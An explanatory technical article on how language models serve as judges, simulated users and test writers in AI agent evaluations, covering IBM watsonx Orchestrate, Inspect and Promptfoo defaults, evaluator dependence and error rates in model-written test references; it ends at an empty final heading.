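# Open language models as evaluators and test writers for AI agents, and the risk of depending on one evaluator

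## What does the evaluator model do in an agent evaluation?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can call tools as well as reply to a user. Tools are functions that a developer has made available to the model, such as a database lookup. Each tool call names a function and supplies its arguments. The model receives the function's output, then calls another tool or replies to the user. Companies use agents to answer questions from staff or to check suppliers, and they usually want to test the agents before using them.

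Testing an agent is harder than testing a model that answers one question at a time. The agent may ask the user something, so a fixed script of user messages soon stops fitting the conversation. A correct reply can be worded in many ways, and an agent can also reach one by luck after a wrong tool call. Many testing tools therefore use a second language model, the evaluator model, to help test the first system, the agent under test. The evaluator model can fill three roles. As test-case generator, it writes the test cases, including the tool calls and the answer that a good agent should produce. As user simulator, it plays the human during the conversation. As judge, it decides whether the agent's actions or answer are good enough. One model often fills all three roles, but different models can fill them.

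A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages and tool calls in one test. The testing tool compares it against a reference, which consists of the expected tool calls and final answer.

IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for building and running agents, includes an evaluation framework that works this way. IBM's documentation calls the agent under test the "target agent", the user simulator the "user agent" and the reference the "ground truth".

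### A test case: one employee's time off

IBM's documentation repeatedly uses the example of an employee with the username "nwaters" who wants to know when they have time off. Niklas Heidloff's *Evaluating Agents in watsonx Orchestrate* describes the agent under test, a human-resources agent with three tools: one finds an employee's assignment ID, one returns a time-off schedule and one lists a manager's direct reports. The schedule tool takes the assignment ID, an internal number, rather than a username, so the agent has to look up the ID first.

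IBM's *Overview* of the framework gives the test case as a short structured file with these contents:

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Story | The user is nwaters and wants their time-off schedule for 1 to 30 January 2025 |
| Starting sentence | "I want to know my time off schedule" |
| Goal graph | assignment lookup → schedule lookup → final answer |
| Arguments of the first call | `username`: nwaters |
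| Arguments of the second call | `assignment_id`: 15778303; `start_date`: 2025-01-01; `end_date`: 2025-01-30 |
| Final answer | "Your time off schedule is on January 5, 2025." |
| Keywords | "January 5, 2025" |

The story is the user simulator's briefing. The goal graph, arguments, answer and keywords make up the reference. For each goal, the graph lists the goals that must come after it. In this example the goals form a simple chain, but a graph can also allow two independent calls to happen in either order.

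A person could write such a file by hand, but IBM offers two quicker ways. One command generates cases from written user stories and tool definitions, and another records a live chat and converts it. IBM's *Creating test cases for evaluation* shows the nwaters file as the output of a recording. The starting sentence comes directly from what the person typed. The framework derives the story and the goals from the conversation, and IBM tells users to review them before relying on them.

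That advice matters because the reference depends on choices that would differ in another recording. Heidloff recorded nearly the same request for *Creating Ground Truth Datasets for Agent Evaluations*, with a period that ran to the end of October, and got three keywords: the start date, the end date and the day off, all in the format 2025-01-05. The reply "You are off on January 5, 2025" contains the only keyword in IBM's file but, if keywords are matched literally, none of the three in Heidloff's.

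### The conversation

To start a run, the framework's code sends the starting sentence to the agent under test, which then chooses its own actions. In Heidloff's sample conversation, this agent asked for the username, called the lookup tool, asked for the start date and then the end date, called the schedule tool and gave the answer.

The evaluator model's first role in a test is to answer the agent's questions as the user. The framework gives it the story and a prompt for playing the user, and it writes each of the user's messages. Nobody scores these messages, but they can determine whether the agent passes. In Heidloff's sample chat, the person gave 3 March as the end date. The answer was still 5 January because the tools return hardcoded data, but the reference in IBM's file expects an end date of 30 January, so the conversation would fail a comparison with it. A simulated user who replied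 "the end of the month" could cause a similar failure, since a reasonable agent might interpret that as 31 January.

The tools are code. In IBM's sample, a function much like the lookup tool holds a small table that maps "nwaters" to 15778303, and it returns "not found" for any name not in the table. IBM's *Governance Agent Lab Guide*, a training exercise built around a different agent, states that a tool always gives the same output for the same input. In the HR case, the agent has no legitimate way to get the number 15778303 without the first call, so its appearance in the second call is good evidence that the lookup worked.

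Code also limits the conversation to 20 turns by default. When the conversation ends, the framework compares the trajectory with the reference. Code can check the tool names and their order, such as whether the schedule lookup came after the assignment lookup, but arguments need a more careful comparison.

### Matching the arguments

By default, IBM's framework uses strict matching, so the agent's value must equal the expected one. According to IBM's *Evaluating agents and tools*, the comparison ignores differences in capitalisation, value type and the order of lists and keys. For example, "NWaters" matches "nwaters", and the number 15778303 matches the same digits stored as text, but a different date fails.

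Strict matching works well for IDs and dates but badly for free text. In the lab guide, for example, an agent rates the risk of outside suppliers and then writes an entry to an audit log. For one supplier, the entry's decision field in the reference is "HIGH risk - escalate for review", but the agent writes "HIGH risk". The run fails even though the agent called the right tool and gave the right rating. IBM lists this as a known issue and says to fix it by editing the reference.

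Fuzzy matching exists for fields like that one. Through mid-2026 IBM documented it as a chain of three methods. The framework first used a language model to judge whether the two values meant the same thing. If that step was not available, it fell back to embeddings, and then to comparing the words themselves. By late November 2026 IBM had dropped the model from the description, so the chain now starts with embeddings. The evaluator model therefore no longer makes this decision, although it may well still do so for a team on an older release.

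An embedding is a list of numbers that a small neural network computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The framework compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and the default threshold for a match is 0.8. The network is a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, that only produces embeddings, and it stays the same when the evaluator model is replaced.

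The last resort, token similarity, compares only characters and words. IBM uses a weighted score from the fuzzywuzzy software library. The score is 90 out of 100 when a moderately longer text contains the shorter one in full, so "HIGH risk" would pass the 0.8 threshold against the lab guide's longer phrase, and "approve" would pass against "do not approve". Fuzzy matching of any kind is off unless the developer enables it, which seems a sensible default.

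The other two modes loosen the check in simpler ways. With optional matching, the agent may leave out an argument, but any value it supplies must match exactly. A developer could use this mode for the two dates if the schedule tool defaulted to the current month. With ignored matching, the framework skips the argument, which helps with session tokens and other values that change on every run. A developer can also ignore every argument of a call, so that the framework checks only the tool's name. In the HR case, an agent that fetched somebody else's schedule would then pass.

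Other vendors divide the checking between code and a model differently. Apple's *ArgumentMatcher*, part of its evaluation framework, lets a developer require that an argument be present, have an exact value, fall within a range or match a text pattern, or have a language model do the comparison. The developer chooses separately for each argument, and a reader of the test can see which ones the model judges.

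### Judging the answer

The judge usually evaluates the agent's final reply. IBM's overview describes this comparison in two ways that don't entirely agree, first as an exact match with the expected response and then as a check that the agent produced a high-quality summary that addresses the query. An exact match would need no judge, and almost no agent would pass it.

The nwaters case shows why a language model is attractive as a judge. In Heidloff's sample conversation, the agent gave the day off as 2025-01-05, while the keyword in the reference is "January 5, 2025". Promptfoo, another tool for testing language-model applications, has a code-based check, listed in its *Deterministic metrics*, that passes only if the output contains every string on a list. That check would fail the agent's reply every time, no matter who ran it. A language model can recognise that both strings name the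 same day.

IBM uses the same default model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate the user and to judge the results. The configuration has separate templates for matching keywords and matching meaning, which suggests that a model does both, though IBM does not say so explicitly. The outcome appears in the results as a percentage labeled Text Match.

For new test cases, IBM now prefers to use the judge more directly. The developer writes an assertion, a plain statement about the conversation, and the judge returns pass or fail with one sentence of reasoning. For nwaters, the assertion might be "The agent told the user that their time off falls on 5 January 2025." The developer chooses whether the judge reads the whole conversation or only the last message. If the conversation does not contain enough information to decide, the assertion fails. This method avoids the disagreement over date formats and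 leaves the verdict entirely to the model.

IBM's *Rubric Evaluations* describes a looser variant, in which the judge marks each of the developer's criteria as pass or fail and the score is the fraction that pass. An agent that meets two of three criteria gets 0.67. With assertions, a single failure fails the test case.

Code then combines the pieces into a true-or-false result that IBM calls journey success. It is true only if the agent made every required tool call, in the right order and with the expected arguments, and gave an acceptable final answer. A second figure, which IBM's *Agent Ops* defines as the percentage of goals met, shows how far a failed run got. Under the lab guide's definition, a step counts towards that percentage even if its arguments were wrong, so an nwaters run with the wrong end date could be 100% complete and still unsuccessful.

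All-or-nothing scoring gives the judge more influence than its small share of the work would suggest. In the HR case, code checks two tool calls and four arguments, and the judge checks one sentence. If the judge rejects that sentence, the agent gets no credit for the calls and arguments that code approved.

### Why the evaluator often has open weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the running model. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Such open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Heidloff's configuration file, from an earlier version of IBM's kit, specifies a 405B Llama model both for the simulated user and as the framework's general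 model.

Cost is one reason to pick an open-weight model. Suppose a team runs 200 test cases twice each, and each conversation needs four messages from the simulated user and one judgment. That takes 2,000 calls to the evaluator model, and in most of them it has to read the conversation so far. The cost becomes noticeable if the team repeats this after every change to its agent. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so they compete on price, and a team that already owns the hardware can avoid per-call charges. The largest Llama 3.1 model, however, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs a server with several accelerators.

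A company that runs the evaluator model on its own machines also protects privacy, because it can test with realistic data without sending any of it to an outside provider. A trajectory from the HR agent contains a username, an internal ID and the dates on which someone will be away, and one from a bank's agent contains more sensitive information. IBM supports installations on a customer's own premises, and notes that such an environment may offer only a single model, which then fills every role the test requires.

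The owner of a private model can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can rerun the evaluator that produced earlier scores. A downloaded model file stays the same, but how much this improves repeatability in practice is less clear, because the software and hardware that run the file also affect the output.

Apart from competition on price, only teams that run the model themselves get these advantages, and many teams do not. IBM offers gpt-oss-120b through Groq, Amazon's Bedrock service and its own watsonx.ai. A team that uses one of these hosted copies sends its trajectories to a provider's servers, much as it would with a private model, and depends on the provider to keep the same copy running in the same way. It can still leave and use the same weights elsewhere.

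### Evaluator dependence

Because a model takes part in so many of these steps, a score depends on both the agent and the evaluator. Evaluator dependence is how much a result would change with a different evaluator model. For an agent *A*, write the score as S(A; g, u, j), where *g* is the test-case generator, *u* the user simulator and *j* the judge. The dependence is the change in S when one or more of these three models is replaced while the agent, its tools and the user stories stay fixed. For a team choosing between two agents, their ranking can matter more than the size of the change, because a different evaluator may reverse the ranking.

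In the nwaters case, changing the generator, simulator or judge could turn a pass into a fail even if the agent stayed the same. Generators might write the keyword differently, as "January 5, 2025" or "2025-01-05". Simulators might differ in how exactly they give the end date. A strict judge might insist on the expected wording, while a relaxed one might accept any correct date.

Scores can also change by chance, because agents vary from run to run, and IBM's framework runs each case only once unless the developer asks for more. If a score drops from 80% to 76% after a change of evaluator, the drop may be due entirely to chance. Separating the evaluator's effect from chance requires running the cases several times under each evaluator and comparing the average scores.

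A score that depends little on the evaluator model can still be wrong. The supplier-risk agent rated the supplier correctly, but it failed because code compared its answer, "HIGH risk", with a badly chosen reference. Using a different judge or simulated user would not have changed the result unless it changed the agent's wording.

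## How is the evaluator model chosen, and what happens if nobody chooses it?

A developer can run an agent evaluation without naming an evaluator model, in which case the testing tool picks one by its own rule. IBM's framework has a fixed default. Promptfoo picks an evaluator based on which AI companies' access keys it finds on the machine. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses the model being tested as the evaluator.

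The developer can override any of these choices with one setting. It is harder to be sure which setting is in effect, because each tool has several and some also control something else.

### IBM's current default

In IBM's framework, the `evaluate` command runs the tests. Since version 2.20.0 of the developer kit, released on 11 November 2026, the command has used gpt-oss-120b both to simulate the user and to judge the results.

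The command checks two environment variables, `WATSONX_SPACE_ID` and `WATSONX_APIKEY`, to determine where to find that model. Environment variables are named values that a program reads when it starts, often kept in a text file called `.env`. According to IBM, if both variables have a value, requests go to a copy of the model on watsonx.ai. Otherwise, a service IBM calls the gateway sends them to a copy on Amazon's Bedrock.

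Companies that run the platform on their own premises could fail to meet this condition by mistake. IBM's list of variables for those installations marks `WATSONX_APIKEY` as not required. If a team relies on that note and sets only the space ID, it does not meet the condition, so by IBM's description its requests default to the gateway and a Bedrock model. On a closed network the run would probably stop with an error, which would be better than sending internal trajectories to a host the team never picked.

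To use a different model in both roles, the developer adds one line to the `.env` file:

```
EVAL_MODEL=bedrock/openai.gpt-oss-120b-1:0
```

This line names the model that a team on the gateway would get by default. It is still worth adding because it should keep that model in place if IBM changes the default again.

Giving the two roles different models takes a few more lines in the configuration file. `llm_user_config` controls the simulated user, and `evaluation_config`, which IBM added in 2.20.0, controls the judge. The file below keeps gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user and makes Gemma 4 31B the judge. Gemma is an open-weight model from Google that IBM (2026) added to its platform in October as a public preview.

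```yaml
test_paths:
  - tests/timeoff/
output_dir: results/timeoff
llm_user_config:
  provider_config:
    provider: gateway
    model_id: bedrock/openai.gpt-oss-120b-1:0
evaluation_config:
  provider_config:
    provider: gateway
    model_id: bedrock-mantle/google.gemma-4-31b
```

If the `.env` file names one judge and the configuration file names another, the configuration file should take precedence. IBM does not explicitly say this, but it describes `EVAL_MODEL` as a replacement for the default model, and `evaluation_config` as matching the default unless the developer fills it in.

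The same file can also name a model in a general `provider_config` and in a separate `evaluation_model` field, and it has two ways to specify the simulated user's model. Teams that write their own metrics can set another judge for those. IBM doesn't say which of these fields takes precedence, so it is safest to check the parameters the framework used, which it writes to `results/config.yml` after each run.

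### From Llama 405B to gpt-oss-120b

IBM has not always told users which model was evaluating their agents. *Evaluating Agents in watsonx Orchestrate* (Heidloff, 2025) gives a configuration from version 1.8.0 that uses the 405B Llama model. The configuration loads a prompt file with "llama" in its name, so IBM seems to have written the simulated user's instructions for that family of models. IBM's archived guide to the `evaluate` command in version 1.15.0 names no default evaluator.

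That archived guide does mention `MODEL_OVERRIDE`, an older variable that some teams had to set before the framework would work. At the time, the framework usually reached its models through an IBM service called model-proxy. IBM told customers that everything worked from its Dallas data centre, and that customers in other regions could set `MODEL_OVERRIDE` to a model that IBM named for their region. IBM didn't say why, but the usual evaluator was probably not available outside Dallas.

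| Setting | Evaluator model |
|---|---|
| Heidloff's configuration, version 1.8.0 | Llama 405B |
| `MODEL_OVERRIDE` for London, Tokyo and Toronto | Llama 3.3 70B |
| `MODEL_OVERRIDE` for all other regions outside Dallas | Llama 3.2 90B Vision |
| Default since version 2.20.0 | gpt-oss-120b |

Suppose a company had teams in Tokyo and Frankfurt that both followed these instructions. The teams could have tested the same agent on the same cases with different evaluators and had no reason to suspect it, because each would have seen the override as a fix for a connection problem.

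The region could also determine whether the same model ran an agent and judged it. Heidloff's HR agent ran on Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which IBM also recommended as the override for Frankfurt. If a team in Frankfurt had copied the example and followed that recommendation, one model would have simulated the employee asking about time off, answered as the HR agent, and judged the answer. Heidloff's own settings used a much larger model to simulate the employee and judge the answers.

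`MODEL_OVERRIDE` is still useful for on-premises installations that offer only one model, because it forces the framework to use that model instead of IBM's defaults. IBM does not explain what happens when a `.env` file contains both `MODEL_OVERRIDE` and `EVAL_MODEL`, as an old file updated for the new release easily could.

Version 2.20.0 also changed how `evaluate` reaches its models. Previously, a team that supplied only the address of its Orchestrate instance and an access key could be connected to model-proxy. The command no longer selects that service automatically, so with the same two values it now uses the gateway. According to IBM's release notes, the same release also replaced the simulated user with a second version that replies in a structured format, made `evaluate` compute more metrics by default, and updated the underlying evaluation framework to version 1.6.7.

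A team whose scores shift after this upgrade therefore can't attribute the shift to the evaluator model alone. Setting `EVAL_MODEL` to the old Llama model wouldn't restore the old test, because the simulated user would still be the new version. The team could restore the old simulated user by setting `version: v1` under `llm_user_config` in the configuration file, but it would have to know that the version had changed.

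Old configuration files raise a similar doubt. Heidloff's file specifies Llama in the general `provider_config` and has no `evaluation_config`, which did not exist yet. According to IBM's current description, the default model is the judge if `evaluation_config` is missing. A team that still uses such a file may have had Llama as its judge last year and may now have gpt-oss-120b, while its simulated user still runs on Llama.

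### Which setting controls the test writer?

The evaluator's remaining role is to write test cases, which IBM's framework does with the `generate` command. It is harder to tell which model this command uses, because IBM documents options for the user stories file, the tools file and the output folder, but none for a model, and names no default. The 2.20.0 release notes mention `EVAL_MODEL` only in connection with `evaluate`, and the evaluation guide limits it to user simulation and evaluation. In *Creating Ground Truth Datasets for Agent Evaluations*, Heidloff found that the documentation did not explain how the command worked, and guessed that a language model, perhaps a fine-tuned one, produced the structured output.

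`MODEL_OVERRIDE` is a more likely candidate. IBM presented it as a setting for the whole evaluation framework, most of which depended on model-proxy or watsonx.ai. IBM's *Create consistent evaluation workflows for AI agents*, a tutorial for versions 1.13 and 1.14, runs `generate` and `evaluate` with the same `.env` file, so both commands could have read the variable. This evidence is circumstantial and predates the 2.20.0 changes.

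A developer can check whether `generate` reads `EVAL_MODEL` by setting the variable to the name of a model that does not exist and running the command on one user story. If the command stops with an error about the model, it reads the variable. If it writes a test case as usual, it either ignores the variable or falls back to another model, so the developer can't rely on the variable to choose the test writer. The same check works for `MODEL_OVERRIDE`.

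Until somebody runs that experiment, a team that sets `EVAL_MODEL` should assume it has changed the model in two of the three roles. A report that lists only the `EVAL_MODEL` value as "the evaluator" may leave out the model that wrote the reference. `generate` saves its test cases as ordinary files, so a team that reuses them keeps the same reference even if IBM replaces the model behind the command.

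### Inspect: the tested model as the fallback

Inspect separates a job from the model that does it. The author of a test, which Inspect calls a task, refers to a role such as "grader", Inspect's name for the judge. The person who runs the task then assigns a model to the role. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the built-in scorers look for a judge in this order:

1. a model that the task's author passed directly to the scorer;
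2. the model assigned to the grader role;
3. the model that Inspect is testing.

Under this order, a judge that the author hardcoded in the scorer overrides one that the user assigns on the command line. Settings in Inspect mostly work the other way round. *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, which sets rules for the public test collection Inspect Evals, describes four layers of configuration: the task's own code, a function called `task_with()` that modifies a finished task, environment variables, and the command line. Later layers generally override earlier ones, so a user who knows this would expect a judge set on the command line to replace a hardcoded one, but it doesn't. The standard lists a hardcoded judge among the patterns to avoid.

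If nobody has chosen a judge, Inspect's final fallback is to have the model being tested grade its own answers. The test still runs and produces a score, but the model may be lenient towards itself. If a team compares several models in one run without assigning the grader role, each model grades its own samples, according to UK AISI's *Using Models*, so the scores being compared come from different judges.

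If the developers of the HR agent compare three models for it and forget to assign a grader, Inspect has each model grade its own output, but the three scores look as if they came from one judge. A strict model could finish last because it marks itself down for a badly formatted date that another model lets through. This difference in strictness would distort the ranking even if no model was biased towards itself.

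A model can easily end up grading itself when a public test is run in the ordinary way. Inspect Evals requires each test in its collection to work with a standard command that names the test and the model to be tested, but no grader. It also recommends that test authors select the grader through the grader role. If an author follows both guidelines but sets no default grader, the standard command uses the tested model as the grader.

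Authors can prevent this by supplying a default or by demanding an explicit choice. A default, written as `get_model(role="grader", default="...")`, keeps the standard command working. Marking the role as required makes Inspect stop with an error when nobody has assigned it:

```python
scorer=model_graded_qa(
    model_role=ModelRole("grader", required=True)
)
```

The user then has to name the judge:

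```
inspect eval timeoff.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
    --model-role grader=groq/openai/gpt-oss-120b
```

For results that a team plans to publish or compare over time, raising an error when no evaluator is chosen seems better than using a default. The user has to set one extra option, which guarantees that somebody chose the evaluator. A default is easier for newcomers, which is a fair reason to prefer it for a public collection, provided the documentation names the model.

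A custom scorer can also miss the user's choice of grader because of timing. UK AISI warns that Inspect works out model roles when the evaluation begins, which may be after the task's setup code has run. A scorer that looks up its grader during setup won't find the user's assignment and may use another model, even though the user typed the right option. Looking up the grader inside the scoring function avoids this problem.

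Authors can define any number of other roles, and the fallback applies to those too. For example, an author might create a "user" role for a simulated user. If nobody assigns a model to it, a plain request for that role returns the tested model, which then writes both sides of the conversation. Checking only the grader would not reveal the problem, because the judge might still be an independent model.

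Inspect records the roles in its logs, where a reader can check them afterwards. If the log of a model-graded test lists no grader, either the author hardcoded a judge or the model being tested may have judged its own output. A reader can find out which from the task's code.

Teams that use both tools could also confuse two similarly named variables. In IBM's framework, `EVAL_MODEL` selects the evaluator, whereas in Inspect, `INSPECT_EVAL_MODEL` selects the model to be tested. Someone who sets the Inspect variable expecting it to work like IBM's may test the intended judge by mistake, and if the grader role is empty, that model will also grade itself.

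### Promptfoo: credentials and a setting with two jobs

Promptfoo chooses its default judge based on the credentials it finds. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* says that keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Mistral or Azure OpenAI, or a login for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, can each activate a different default. Two colleagues can run the same test file and get different judges because one has an OpenAI key and the other an Anthropic key. The judge can also change when a test moves from a developer's laptop to the company's build server. Adding a key for an unrelated project may change the judge of every test that does not name one.

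A developer can name the judge with the `--grader` option on the command line, on a single check, or in the `options` of one test or the whole suite. A judge named on a single check takes precedence over the suite's. If promptfoo finds no judge in any of these places, for the most common kinds of check it tries `defaultTest.provider` before falling back on the default from the credentials. That setting is mainly for naming the target, which is promptfoo's term for the model or application under test.

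A team can therefore choose a judge without realising it. Suppose a developer sets `defaultTest.provider` to GPT-4.1 so that every test uses the same target. If the file doesn't specify a judge, GPT-4.1 both writes and grades the answers. The setting for the judge is `defaultTest.options.provider`, which differs by one word, so a reviewer could easily confuse the two.

The explicit setting works in an ordinary run, but not always in promptfoo's red-team runs, where the tool attacks an application to see whether it misbehaves. There Promptfoo reverses the order: it uses `defaultTest.provider` as the judge even if `defaultTest.options.provider` names another model. A team could test an agent's ordinary behaviour with an independent judge, then test its safety with the same file and have the agent's own model decide whether the attacks succeeded. Promptfoo's recommended remedy is to keep the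 target out of `defaultTest` altogether:

```yaml
providers:
  - openai:gpt-4.1
defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: ollama:chat:llama3.3:70b
```

Here the target is GPT-4.1 and the judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which runs on the team's own machine through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. This setup works in both kinds of run.

Promptfoo's *About the Grader* says that in red-team runs, `redteam.provider` sets both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the results. Promptfoo suggests setting it to a local model to save money on grading, but still using Promptfoo's remote service to generate the attacks, because local models write considerably worse attacks. If a team also turns off remote generation to keep its data on its own machines, the local model does both jobs. A small model might then write weak attacks and grade the agent as having resisted them.

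The same judge name can also send requests to a different server. Teams that run an open-weight judge themselves often give promptfoo detailed settings for it, including their own server's address. Promptfoo warns that if an individual check names its judge in shorthand, the check does not inherit any of those settings. It could then send the agent's reply to OpenAI's public service, for example. A company that chose an open-weight judge for privacy should therefore search its test files for shorthand names as well as checking the main setting.

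### A test that can change by itself

IBM's *Governance Agent Lab Guide*, the training exercise with the supplier-risk agent, shows how these gaps combine. Its configuration sets the number of runs and the simulated user's style of reply, but names no model for the user or the judge. IBM asks students to install version 1.20.0 of the developer kit "or later", in effect, through a line in the list of required software:

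```
ibm-watsonx-orchestrate>=1.20.0
```

A student who sets up the exercise today will normally get a much newer version than one who did so when 1.20.0 was current. The guide's four environment variables include the Orchestrate instance's address and key, but not the two variables that select watsonx.ai. With version 2.20.0 or later, the run therefore uses the gateway and gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock. With an earlier version, it may have gone through model-proxy, with whatever evaluator that version used.

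The agent in the exercise also runs on gpt-oss-120b, through Groq. With the current default, one model assesses the suppliers, plays the employee who asks for the assessments, and judges the agent's answers. The exercise doesn't specify this arrangement, which arises because IBM's default happens to match the agent's model. The copies run on different companies' servers, and a quick comparison of the two settings could miss that `groq/openai/gpt-oss-120b` and `bedrock/openai.gpt-oss-120b-1:0` are the same model.

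The student's region could also have mattered. The sample address points to `us-south`, IBM's name for its Dallas region. Students in other regions who used model-proxy could have needed to set `MODEL_OVERRIDE`, which is not one of the guide's four variables, and would have ended up with one of the smaller Llama models.

This matters little for a training exercise. But people tend to reuse working examples, and a company that used the same files as the template for its own tests would have a problem if it relied on the scores to decide whether an agent was ready. IBM released four versions of the kit between 15 September and 11 November 2026. A team that always installs the latest version could have compared scores from October and November without noticing that the evaluator might have changed in between.

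The repair takes two lines. One replaces `>=1.20.0` with an exact version, such as `==2.20.0`, so that the software doesn't change by itself. The other sets `EVAL_MODEL`, which names the evaluator for the two roles that the variable covers. The name should identify one particular model, because the model behind a general label such as "frontier" could change while the label stayed the same. In 2.20.0, IBM replaced `watsonx-orchestrate/frontier` with a label that names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

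These lines record what the team intended, but a setting elsewhere may still override them. A short script could read `results/config.yml` after each run and reject the scores if the simulated user or the judge is not the expected model. If the team keeps that file with the scores, it can also check old results later. The team should remove any access token before storing the file, since the configuration that Heidloff published has a field for one.

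## How does a model write test cases, and how often are they wrong?

The framework scores the agent against a reference, whichever evaluator model a team chooses, and a model can write that reference through IBM's `generate` command. The command takes two files. The first lists user stories, one per row, with the name of the agent that should handle each. In IBM's example, an employee gives an email address and asks for this year's holiday calendar. The second file defines the agent's tools in Python, with a written description of each tool and a type for each argument, such as text or whole number. The command accepts only Python tools for now, so teams whose agents use other kinds have to record their test cases or write them by hand.

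### From a story to a reference

Suedbroecker, in *Testing AI Agents with the watsonx Orchestrate Agent Developer Kit (ADK)*, printed the log of a complete run. The example is Galaxium Travels, a fictional company that sells flights between planets. Its agent has one tool, which lists every available flight. Suedbroecker wrote two stories, "What can you do for me?" and "How to get the available flights?", and the framework processed them in four steps:

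1. A model proposed a plan for each story, which is a list of tool calls with their arguments.
2. The framework ran those calls and stored the output, in this case ten flights.
3. It saved the results in a file called a snapshot.
4. From the snapshot it wrote two test cases per story.

Because the second step runs the real tools, the expected answer depends on the data at that moment. Only one of the ten flights goes to Pluto, and "Pluto" is among the keywords in the reference. If the company drops that flight, an agent that correctly lists the other nine may fail the test. The second step can also have side effects. IBM tells users to set their tools' credentials before they run `generate`, so a story about cancelling a booking might cancel a real one while the framework is still writing the test. A team whose tools can change real data should connect them to a test system first.

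The model wrote a wrong reference for the first story. A user who asks "What can you do for me?" wants to know what the agent can do, and the agent can answer without a tool. The model planned a flight lookup anyway, and the resulting test case opens with a request for available flights. The model wrote the same plan for the second story, so two different questions produced tests of the same single tool call.

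Suedbroecker then ran the first case. The agent called the flight tool and listed all ten flights, and the framework accepted the answer. But the framework gave the run zero on both measures of correct tool use and recorded the journey as a failure. The reference names the tool `getFlights_tool_localhost`, while the log shows a call to `get_flights_tool_localhost`. Suedbroecker does not connect the failure to the two spellings, but a comparison that treated them as different tools would produce this result.

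### Recording a conversation instead

The `record` command turns each chat session with the agent into one test case. IBM advises starting a new session for every case and finishing the conversation before stopping the recorder, because stopping early may save an incomplete test. If the agent passes work to an external agent, the recorded reference contains the final answer but no tool calls, so the test can't check how the answer was produced.

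A generated reference reflects a model's interpretation of what the story requires, whereas a recorded one reflects what the agent did. If the agent made a needless call or gave a wrong answer during the recording, that mistake becomes the expected behaviour unless somebody removes it. IBM suggests using recordings to compare configurations of an agent, such as different language models, but a new model may then lose marks for taking a route that is as good as the recorded one but different.

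IBM's advice to review test cases applies only to recorded ones. The company says generated test cases "serve as ground truth", but Suedbroecker's example suggests they need review at least as much.

### Ways a test case can be wrong

The simplest error is a wrong expected value. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes one in τ²-Bench, a widely used set of customer-service tests. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The test required the text "1628", a total that included the reservations being cancelled. The agent therefore failed, even though it had made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state.

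A reference can also include only one of several valid paths. Suppose Galaxium's agent had a second tool that searches by destination. It could then find flights to Mars either by searching for Mars or by listing every flight and picking out the right ones. If the goal graph names only one of the two tools, an agent that uses the other will fail the test.

Some test writers avoid this problem by ignoring the path the agent took. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the database after the run shows the change the task should have caused, and accepts any route to that change. This works well for tasks that change something, but it is risky when the correct outcome is no change, such as refusing a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor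 of τ²-Bench.

Sometimes the agent cannot reach the goal because the request is ambiguous, the story leaves out a necessary detail, or no tool does what the user wants. In the HR test case, a username missing from the story would be easy to overlook, because the test writer might invent one and IBM's sample lookup tool would return "not found" without raising an error.

Correct test cases can still make a poor test set. If the cases are too alike, passing twenty may show little more than passing one. If they are too easy, every agent passes and the scores can't separate a good agent from a mediocre one.

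### How wrong references limit the score

Suppose a team generates 50 test cases and 5 of them have a wrong expected value. Under strict matching, an agent that does everything right fails those 5, so the highest score it can get is

(50 − 5) / 50 = 90%.

The errors lower other agents' scores too. An agent that handles 80% of requests correctly should pass, on average, 36 of the 45 sound cases and none of the 5 faulty ones, for a score of 72%. A team that requires 75% before release would then hold back an agent that meets its standard. An agent that made the same 5 mistakes as the test writer could score above 90%, which is more than a perfect agent would.

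A small error rate per argument is enough to produce 5 bad cases. The HR test case has four expected arguments, and one wrong argument makes the whole case wrong. If a model gets each argument wrong 2.5% of the time, independently of the others, the share of cases with at least one error is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6%, which is roughly 5 cases in 50.

Tests that are too lenient raise the lowest possible score. If 3 of the 45 cases that look sound pass any agent, including one that does nothing, scores can range only from 6% to 90% instead of from 0 to 100%.

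### Measured error rates

For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) used software to generate 580 tasks in ten areas, including airlines, banking and telehealth. The software replayed each reference against the tools, and a model settled the cases where the replay was inconclusive. People then reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101, or 17%, needed correction. The reviewers also looked for unclear goals, missing information and conflicts with company policy, so some of the 101 may have had correct expected values.

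*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a lower rate from a smaller check of model-written tasks for agents that operate ordinary software. In a random sample of 144 tasks, 8 (about 6%) were invalid, mainly because they were ambiguous, lacked information or required functions that the software didn't have.

Errors can produce false passes as well as false failures. For *EDGEGEN* (2026), which generates unusual cases for tool-calling agents, people re-examined 10 airline runs that had received full marks and confirmed only 6 as correct. Of the other 4, one was a judge's mistake and another came from a task with missing details. Ten runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result is a good reason to read some of the passes too.

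These rates look less bad when compared with those for tests that people wrote. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) compared τ²-Bench, which it counts among the largely hand-written benchmarks, with a later corrected version. Leaving out tasks with trivial fixes, it counted 8 invalid tasks among 50 for airlines (16%) and 9 among 86 for shops (10%). The studies define an invalid task differently, so they can't show whether people or models make more mistakes, but they suggest that hand-written references would also need checking.

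### Does it matter which model writes the tests?

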